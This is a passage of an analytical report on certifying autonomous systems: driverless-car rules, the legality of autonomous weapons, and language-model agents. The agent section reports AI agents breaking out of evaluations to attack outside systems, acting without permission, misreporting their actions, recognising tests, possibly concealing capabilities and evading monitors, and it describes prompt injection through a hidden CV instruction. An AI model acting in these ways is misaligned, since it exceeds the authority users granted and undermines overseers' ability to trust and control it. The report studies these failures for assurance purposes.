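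Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarises the evidence a manufacturer must provide. The table compares these requirements with the British system, which includes type approval under the UN rules.

| | UN rules | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A safety management system for development and use | Checked during type approval |
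| Before approval | A safety case backed by simulation, track tests and road trials | Type approval, then evidence that the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally |
| Standard | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, with better road safety overall |
| In use | Continuous monitoring, reports and stored driving data | A regulator with powers to demand data and impose sanctions, independent investigations and a yearly report on the fleet |

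The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, because most rare situations will be tested only in simulation. If simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, the test results will be too optimistic.

The rules contain few fixed tests. According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative said in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. The central standard is also open to interpretation. Under a proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no approach would be presumed better than another.

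That choice can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h hits a pedestrian who stepped out 28 metres ahead. A careful driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared would stop in about 24 metres and avoid the collision. If the careful driver is assumed to react in 1.25 seconds, the stopping distance is about 31 metres and the collision looks unavoidable. Two manufacturers could defend different reaction times and reach opposite conclusions about the same car, so the authority has to examine the benchmark as closely as the car's performance.

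The countries voted under two agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that voted under the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the rules into its own law, and may notify the forum if it is unable to.

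Reports of the vote described the rules as adopted, but the 1958 version was formally still a draft afterwards. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (electrive, 2026) notes that approval under the regulation will not by itself put driverless cars on public roads.

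Mutual recognition makes the first authority's judgement very important. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) record that Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. One expert team may therefore assess a safety case on behalf of dozens of countries. This avoids repeated work, but if the team overlooks a weak argument, the countries that recognise the approval also accept the mistake.

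The forum is already considering changes. A proposed amendment would require a car to bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, such as a controlled stop, when there isn't enough time to hand over to a person. A British paper from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several manufacturers. Responsibility would then have to be divided carefully, because a system that keeps a safe distance in a small car may not do so in a heavy van with weaker brakes.

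### Britain's ten principles

In Britain the transport secretary will use a statement of safety principles to decide whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test. The ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* cover traffic law, control of the vehicle, hazards, weather, predictable behaviour, emergency services and the vehicle's own limits. They also cover safety for all groups, safe interaction with vulnerable road users, and local conditions. Under the draft, the transport secretary is to have "particular regard" to these principles, which leaves more room for judgement than National Law Review's statement that a vehicle must meet them.

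The tenth principle sets the strictest standard of evidence. Any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. A company couldn't then use crash rates from Phoenix to justify a service in London. Developers can't get a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers from crash records, so they will probably have to use driving examiners or models of a careful driver instead.

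The principles do not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person. The department also wants to deal with cyber security and explainability in other parts of the framework. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports the narrow scope but asks for a public guide to where the framework addresses each concern. It expects the remaining consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. Until the authorisation process exists, officials intend to use their test of driving behaviour for commercial pilot schemes.

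Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was unambitious given what the machines can do, and wanted a higher one. Research by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. Another respondent warned that very cautious cars might provoke people to drive aggressively. The department supported the lower standard, partly because a stricter one could delay the safety benefits.

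### Whether monitoring closes the gap

Supporters of these rules have a good argument against fixed tests. A regulator can only list the situations it has thought of, and a manufacturer can tune its car to pass tests based on that list. In a safety case, the manufacturer must explain why the car will also cope with situations that aren't listed, and monitoring can expose mistakes in the explanation. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP in a report published by The Korea Herald that the rules were "not a compromise on safety".

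The opposing argument is that a safety case can be complete on paper and still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades and had left many hazards open or unclassified. A driverless car manufacturer has a strong commercial reason to make a similar assumption, and the authority examining its work may have fewer specialists than it does.

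Monitoring can correct a mistaken approval, but how quickly depends on the size of the fleet and the severity of the harm. Suppose 100 cars each drive 40,000 miles in their first year in Britain, or 4 million miles in total. By Waymo's benchmark for American cities, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance. Cars with twice the human rate would have about 30, and the excess would be distinguishable from chance about nine times in ten. But at the rate Teoh and colleagues give, human drivers would average only 0.09 fatal crashes. Even cars ten times as likely to be in a fatal crash would have a 41% chance of completing the year without one.

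Regulators can learn faster from events more common than crashes, such as illegal manoeuvres and near misses. They also need honest reports. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits within about three weeks. The state accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, and the company later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The UN requirement to store driving data should make it harder to mislead regulators, provided that investigators can obtain the data without the company choosing what they see.

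The new rules therefore narrow only part of the assurance gap. They require evidence about a company's methods that many earlier road trials lacked, and they give authorities a reason to keep monitoring cars after approval. But they do not provide evidence, before a car is used, that it will kill fewer people than careful drivers would. The British department acknowledges this fairly openly when it explains why it has no numerical target. An approval that simply declares a car "as safe as a careful and competent driver" would hide the gap again. A more accurate approval would state which harms the evidence covers, how confident the authority is about each, and what monitoring result would end the approval. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, is similarly cautious in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, which calls the regulations a beginning rather than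 "definitive validation" of the technology.

### Features the approved systems share

The metro, the aircraft and the diagnostic program each have a narrow task and failures that people can recognise, such as two trains in one block or a patient whose disease the reading centre found and the program missed. Their developers also found ways to exclude situations that the evidence doesn't cover. Platform doors keep people off the track, staff choose the flight route, and IDx-DR rejects photographs that it cannot grade.

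Each system can hand over or end its task tolerably, but some take longer than others. A train can stop at once and a clinic can send a patient to a specialist, but the aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, so redundancy matters more for it than for the diagnostic program. The authorities also assessed a fixed design, so the evidence applied to the version that went into use.

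The strength of the evidence matched the severity of failure most clearly for the metro and IDx-DR. Proof and fail-safe equipment supported a strict requirement for trains, and a trial of 900 patients was enough for a screening program with a modest target. The match is harder to judge for the EH216-S without the manufacturer's full analysis.

Three approved systems are not enough to show that these features are sufficient for approval, and an authority might still refuse a system that had them all. The features are more useful for finding where a new proposal will need additional evidence. A driverless city taxi, for example, can usually pull over, but people may step in front of it anywhere on its route, and its software changes many times a year, so its approval depends much more on monitoring than the approval of the Paris trains did.

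## Weapons: whether unpredictability rules out approval

The civil systems that won approval work in places where their operators can keep most surprises out. A weapon faces an enemy who is trying to create surprises. It is also meant to do damage, so its approval depends on where the damage falls. One argument holds that this rules out some autonomous weapons altogether:

1. Armed forces may use a weapon only if they can foresee its effects and limit them as the law requires.
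2. Nobody can foresee and limit the effects of some autonomous weapons.
3. Therefore, no authority can lawfully approve those weapons.

The conclusion follows from the premises but covers only "some" weapons. Most of the dispute is about which weapons the second premise describes and whether better methods could change that.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, makes the best-known version of the argument that unpredictability rules out approval. In 2021 it recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal reasoning. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, prohibits weapons that are "indiscriminate by nature", meaning that nobody can direct them at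 a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances.

The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape or a radar signal, and it strikes whatever matches a stored target profile. The user knows the profile but not which object will match it, or exactly when and where. This definition includes landmines, which engineers would usually call automatic.

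Since nobody intervenes later, the ICRC concludes that a commander has to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before switching the weapon on, for the whole area and time it will be active. It considers this possible only under strict limits. Suppose a civilian vehicle strays into an area once every ten hours on average. A weapon active for 15 minutes has a 2.5% chance of meeting one, while one left on for three days is almost certain to.

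The type of target matters too. A warship or a tank is a military objective by nature and will still be one in an hour. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon with the same radar signal.

People are harder still, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and their status can change within seconds. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the first edition of the same paper, points out that states disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may also look to a sensor like one about to fire it. The ICRC therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in addition to the ban on unpredictable ones.

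### How much prediction the law requires

The ban on unpredictable weapons is aimed at systems whose workings are opaque. The ICRC argues that using a weapon amounts to "blind firing" if the user can't understand, predict or explain its output. It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation. It also thinks complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because a commander could predict their behaviour only as a probability distribution.

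That last reason would also rule out artillery, which is predictable only as a probability distribution. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about 94% land within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150 metres. The gunner can't predict where the next shell will fall, but can aim far enough from a village to make hitting it unlikely. A swarm is a problem because its distribution may be unknown, or may change when the enemy does something new.

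A commander can also limit a weapon's effects without being able to explain its outputs. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for 20 minutes could strike anywhere in an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. If a separate device cuts the motor whenever the drone leaves a circle one kilometre in radius, the area shrinks to about 3 square kilometres. If that circle lies in open sea and contains only enemy warships, the drone has nothing else to hit, however opaque its neural network is. Engineers can test the device, a runtime monitor, by conventional means, but they also have to protect it from false position signals sent by an enemy. No such device can enforce the rule "do not attack anyone who is surrendering", because nobody can write that rule in terms of sensor readings.

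Landmines, by contrast, have a very predictable mechanism, since they explode when someone steps on them, but their users can't foresee who that will be, possibly years later. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them agreed to ban the kind that a person triggers. A weapon therefore needs more than a predictable mechanism to be approved, and it may not need to be explainable. The second premise is best supported for weapons that nobody can confine to a place and time where every likely mistake would be tolerable.

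### Legal review and the rules in Washington and London

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined it to review its own new weapons. No international body certifies them. The reviewers determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This review is separate from safety certification. A rifle that often injures its owner could pass the legal review, while a poison gas shell that is safe to handle would fail it.

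The reviewers need to know what the weapon will do, so a gap in assurance is also a legal problem. The ICRC says states must repeat the review if a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. A weapon that retrains itself during a battle would need a new review during the battle. This is a strong argument against weapons that learn in use. Aviation regulators exclude learning in service for a similar reason. The argument does not apply to a learned component whose parameters stay fixed after approval.

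The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. It also has a rule specifically for autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. If machine learning changes how the system operates, they have to test it again.

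Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exemptions include supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

The requirement to test against an adaptive enemy addresses the central problem, but it is the hardest to meet. Researchers kept finding new ways to beat the Go program KataGo after each repair, and an enemy on a battlefield has more options than a Go player. The directive does not specify how many failures are too many, so the officials have to decide case by case.

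OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the department still cited the 2023 text. In May 2025, the defense secretary had ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff to 46, roughly half its previous size. A January 2026 strategy memorandum had also required the department to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. Neither step changed the directive's requirements, but having fewer independent testers makes it harder to know whether a weapon has met them.

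Britain has joined the protocol, and lawyers in the Ministry of Defence carry out the reviews it requires. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the policy, people may exercise enough control through the weapon's design and the limits they set beforehand, so it does not require anyone to supervise the weapon in real time. The directive JSP 936 followed in November 2024, and the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a shift towards more autonomy in the armed forces. "Context-appropriate" is flexible enough to cover both a missile defence gun and a loitering drone, but a reviewer can't use it to judge a weapon without further guidance.

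### Reliability depends on the setting

One reply to the argument is that a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it and where. For example, a weapon might attack 99% of the tanks it meets and mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank.

| | Desert | Edge of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in the area | 50 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles in the area | 10 | 20,000 |
| Tanks attacked | 49.5 | 49.5 |
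| Civilian vehicles attacked | 0.01 | 20 |
| Share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles | 0.02% | 29% |

The software is the same in both places, so a reviewer who knew only its error rate couldn't tell whether its effects were acceptable. The reply is correct, and the ICRC accepts much of it. Its paper treats reliability as dependent on the specific circumstances, and it would allow autonomous weapons to be used against objects that are military objectives by nature where no civilians are present.

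But the reply doesn't work for every weapon. The law considers all the normal or expected circumstances, so a maker can't justify a weapon meant for cities by showing that it works in a desert. The setting may also change after the weapon is activated, for instance if refugees leave the city by the desert road. The enemy can change it deliberately by making decoys or hiding tanks among lorries. The ICRC concludes that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A trial on a test range is therefore likely to underestimate the error rate in war.

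### Defensive systems already in service

Defenders of autonomy also point out that navies have used the Phalanx gun since about 1980. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at targets without a person choosing them. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which intercept incoming rockets in a similar way.

These weapons show that a weapon can win approval even if a person does not choose every target. They are weaker evidence about newer designs, because they work under unusually favourable conditions. For example, few civilian objects fly directly at a warship at missile speed. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now in use operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, and almost all have an operator who supervises them and can intervene. Their responses also follow rules that their designers wrote, so they are closer to automation than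 to autonomy.

Even these conditions have not prevented deadly mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the operators, who had very little time, accepted the classification. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A Defense Science Board task force found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. Supervision added less protection than it appeared to, much as it did for the drivers who watched their car hit an obstacle. The precedent therefore supports approving narrow defensive uses, but gives little reason to extend approval to drones that search for targets over a wide area.

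### The comparison with soldiers

The first premise must require less than perfect foresight, because that standard would rule out human soldiers along with autonomous weapons. Soldiers panic, misidentify targets and sometimes commit crimes, yet no army has to predict a recruit's every action before issuing a rifle.

The law treats people and weapons differently. It places duties on people, including a duty to stop an attack when the target turns out to be protected, and courts can punish those who ignore it. The ICRC insists that a weapon never decides to attack in the legal sense, because a person decides to launch it. On this view, the right comparison for an autonomous weapon is another weapon the commander could have used. If a remotely controlled drone would achieve the same aim and let its operator call off a strike, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to choose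 it.

That settles who is responsible, but civilians under attack care more about how often each kind of attacker makes mistakes. There would be a serious case for approving an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. A machine doesn't get tired or afraid, and it can hold fire at some risk to itself. But nobody has published error rates for soldiers and autonomous weapons in comparable fighting, so nobody can show that such a weapon exists. An average error rate would also hide faults shared by every copy of a weapon, as it can for driverless cars. If 1,000 drones share software that misreads a certain gesture of surrender, none of them will spare a person who makes it. The comparison with soldiers shows that approval shouldn't require perfect prediction, but the maker still has to show that the weapon should be approved.

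### Anthropic's statement

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the US Department of Defense and refused to drop a condition against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons. He added that these weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

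The statement carries some weight because the company knows its own models well and risked losing business by making it. But the company made it during a contract dispute and gave no failure rates. It concerned general-purpose models, which differ greatly from a small network trained to recognise the outline of a warship. It also described the technology at the time, so it supports withholding approval for now, but not permanently. OpenAI's agreement with the department instead bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or the department's policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends on those rules.

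### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. An expert group produced draft elements for an instrument in July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. This prohibition is close to the first premise of the argument. The draft would also require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied environments.

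The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva to decide what to do next, ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that states instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

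News reports describe the result differently. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the coming work as formal negotiations, but Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, says that countries failed to agree on launching any. The reports agree about the obstacle. The convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding rules that around 100 countries wanted fairly soon. A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

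A binding text would still leave reviewers with much to decide. The July draft would prohibit certain uses, while the ICRC wants a ban that also covers weapons designed in such a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. If only uses were banned, militaries could keep such weapons and would rely on each commander to recognise when the effects are unforeseeable. Banning the designs would stop these weapons at the legal review, but could also exclude an opaque weapon that is safe to use against warships in open sea.

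The draft also says that the functions that identify, select and attack targets must be "adequately" predictable and reliable, and the ICRC wants to keep that word. If a weapon were tested on 3,000 representative civilian vehicles and mistook none for a tank, the rule of three would support a claim that it mistakes fewer than one in 1,000. One state might consider that adequate, and another might demand fewer than one in 100,000, which would require a test on 300,000 vehicles without a mistake. Both results would hold only as long as the test vehicles resembled those in the war.

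## AI agents built on language models

An AI agent built on a language model is a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model writes an instruction for a tool, receives the result as text, and repeats this until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. These agents are the hardest case for certification because they combine several difficulties that most other autonomous systems have in milder forms. For example, nobody knows how to choose 3,000 tasks that resemble everything people will ask of an agent, whereas a tester can at least try to choose 3,000 vehicles that resemble the ones a weapon will encounter in a war.

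### Four difficulties

There is no accepted method for writing an operational design domain for a general-purpose AI agent, so such an agent "cannot be certified" in the "missing method" sense. A taxi company can keep its driverless cars on dry streets in Phoenix, but an agent that browses the web reads text that anyone may have written, and its user may ask it to book a hotel in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon. The problem is easier when an agent has one job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies its method to a government system that evaluates tenders, which has a stated purpose and reads a known kind of document.

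Open-ended tools cause a different problem, because an assessor can't list everything the agent might do with them. Suppose a customer service agent can issue refunds of up to £50, and ordinary software limits it to 1,000 refunds a day. Its refunds can't cost more than £50,000 a day whatever the model does, and an assessor can establish this without studying the model. An agent that writes and runs its own programs has no such list of actions. Without limits on those programs, its safety is impossible to prove in general, as Franco and Gershenson's undecidability result implies. Limits make proof possible again, but they also take away some of the reason for having the agent.

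The model also keeps changing. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Suppose a hospital wants to show, before use, that its agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three it needs 30,000 tasks without such an error, which takes 60 days at 500 tasks a day. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the hospital never finishes testing any version. The supplier may handle millions of tasks a day and could collect the data quickly, but someone still has to judge whether the agent did each task correctly. For many tasks there is no agreed right answer, and assessors compare the AI with an older system or a human process that nobody certified.

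Finally, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. Unlike a brake pad, a language model can detect a test, because it receives its situation as text and details of that text can reveal one. Suppose a model never exceeds its authority when the input looks like a test, but does so one time in ten when it doesn't. If 99% of test runs look like tests, a trial of 3,000 runs would find about three failures, or one in 1,000. If nothing in real use looks like a test, the true rate is one in ten. This is another case where a method is missing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. That is sensible, although a low count could also mean that the signs of recognition don't appear in the text that testers read.

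### Agents outside their scope in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had left a cybersecurity evaluation and reached outside systems while trying to complete their assignment. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other cases OpenAI disclosed, including break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system, a packaging service for Ruby programs and a German coding forum. OpenAI also found more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites.

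On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take about 900 in that time. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

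These cases refute the claim that such agents reliably stay within their scope. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from them, because they don't know how many runs took place without trouble. Several of the cases also occurred in training or testing, so the rate for released products could be quite different.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often some models carry out unauthorised attacks, though only in simulation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, but in a smaller set of tests. Zero failures in 50 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued after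 an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of scope.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model. A model might attack more freely because the scenario looks fake, or less freely because it thinks someone is watching. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. This seems right, because an agent that ignores limits whenever it thinks a situation is unreal will sometimes mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

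### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and did not always report its actions accurately.

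The inaccurate reports may be the more serious fault for assurance, because both users who can't watch every action and investigators rely on the agent's account of its work.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks where earlier models gave up. The two results are probably related. An agent has to push past some obstacles to be useful, but if it never stops, it will eventually cross a limit its user wanted it to respect. Jain said the right balance was hard to find.

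GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear example of a system that a company built but could not adequately assure. OpenAI had trained it and chosen a launch month before concluding that it fell below the company's own standard. The model failed a stated requirement in testing, which is stronger than a lack of evidence that it met the standard. But the press accounts give no failure rates, so they don't establish how much harm a released version would have done. They also don't show that the model could never meet the standard, since OpenAI intends to train the same base model further and use it in later versions. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and no outside body refused approval.

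### Prompt injection

An outsider can also steer an agent away from its task by placing instructions in text that the model will process, which is called a prompt injection attack. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV to approve it, and the model may follow it.

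Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which let text typed into a web form run as a command. Engineers fixed it by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly.

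Filters and training reduce the risk, but an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. David C recommends assuming that an attacker might control every tool the agent has, and using ordinary software to limit what those tools can do. An agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he writes, the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

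This advice is narrower than a ban and more useful to someone deciding about a particular system. Occasional manipulation is acceptable in a tool that summarises restaurant reviews, but not in an agent that reads outside email and controls the valves in a chemical plant. The claim that the weakness is permanent is based on how present models work, not on a theorem, so "no accepted method yet" is more accurate than "impossible to prove". Where restricting privileges is the only remedy, the loss of function also matters, because an email assistant that can't send email is much less useful.

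### The case for keeping these models out

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) goes much further. It calls for a moratorium on generative AI, including language models, in weapons and every other system that could injure or kill people. The moratorium would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations (false or invented outputs) and developers have access to real-world test facilities.

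A drone needs skills, such as balanced flight, and rules, such as staying inside a set area. Conventional software and older kinds of machine learning handle both well. Under greater uncertainty, a drone needs knowledge and expertise. Cummings gives the example of a plant in Iraq that the United States bombed in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk factory, the Americans said it made biological weapons, and people still dispute who was right. Developers hope that a language model can replace human judgement in such cases, but hallucinations would add uncertainty where it is already greatest.

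Much of the supporting evidence is old. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4 succeeded in about 12% of planning attempts, and hallucinated at rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. By September 2026 OpenAI had judged that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools, could find new security flaws and develop attacks on secure systems without a person directing each step. The planning scores are therefore weak evidence about current models. Cummings also wrongly claims that neural networks give a different output every time they run on the same input. Much of the variation in a language model comes from deliberate randomness in choosing words, which a developer can switch off. Switching it off wouldn't make the model much more reliable, because a model that always gives the same answer to one question may still give a wrong answer to a slightly different one.

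The demand that hallucinations be predictable is the stronger part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4. It could mean predicting each hallucination, but human operators would fail the same test. If it only requires a reliable estimate of how often a model hallucinates in a stated use, developers could meet it for some narrow tasks by ordinary testing, and the moratorium would end one use at a time.

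In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face object to the degree of autonomy, not the technology. They classify agents by how much control the user gives up, and argue that the risks to people increase with each level. That is plausible, and the incidents of 2026 fit it. But it is a stronger reason to choose the lowest level that will do the job than to ban fully autonomous agents completely, because a ban also requires showing that no use of them could be worth the risks. Keeping a person in control also has limits, as the delay in stopping the September training run suggests.

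Others accept much of this diagnosis but not the prohibition. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, yet recommends strict governance and testing rather than outright bans. In *Assured Autonomy* (2026), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that the more autonomy a system has, the more formal structure it needs around it. A runtime monitor can enforce limits such as a warehouse's capacity or a hospital's stock of blood, but it can't as easily check whether an agent has misled a supplier.

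### Arguing that a model cannot do the harm

Developers who favour safety cases think they can argue for a model's safety without predicting each output. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the three arguments typical of such cases. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm (an alignment argument).

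Suppose a developer wants to argue from inability that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts list the ways such an attack could happen and the steps each one needs.
2. They design test tasks that are easier than the real steps, so that anything able to carry out the attack should pass them.
3. Testers try hard to make the model succeed, with good tools, extra training and many attempts.
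4. The model fails, so the developer concludes that it could not carry out the attack either.

Showing that a model can't do something under any conditions is attractive for agents because it avoids most of their other difficulties. Nobody then has to specify an operational design domain or explain how the model will behave when no one is watching.

The inability argument weakens quickly as models improve. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model's chance of completing each is independent of the others. At 10% a step, it completes the whole attack once in 100,000 attempts. At 50%, it succeeds once in 32, and 100 attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. At 90%, it succeeds in 59% of attempts. A developer whose model improves from 10% to 50% therefore loses a good inability argument, even though the model still fails each step half the time.

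Better tools or prompts may also raise a model's success rate after the tests, so the developer needs a safety margin, which shrinks with each improvement in the model. Stelling and colleagues mention that a more capable model might also conceal what it can do. Failing a test would then no longer be good evidence of inability. A weak model is unlikely to manage such concealment, so the argument is most trustworthy for weak models, where it is least needed.

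OpenAI can no longer rely much on the argument that its model is incapable of cyberattacks. It rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level in its own framework, because of what the model could do. The model could still be safe to use, but a safety case now has to show that the safeguards work or that the model won't attempt an attack.

### Relying on safeguards or on the model's behaviour

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company combines these two arguments. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, so engineers can find weaknesses first. As a model reaches more users, the argument for its safety has to depend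 more on the model's own behaviour.

Like redundant programs or sensors, the sandbox and the monitor may not fail independently, because a model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be better at evading the monitor. Testing the sandbox with today's strongest models also can't show that it will contain the next one.

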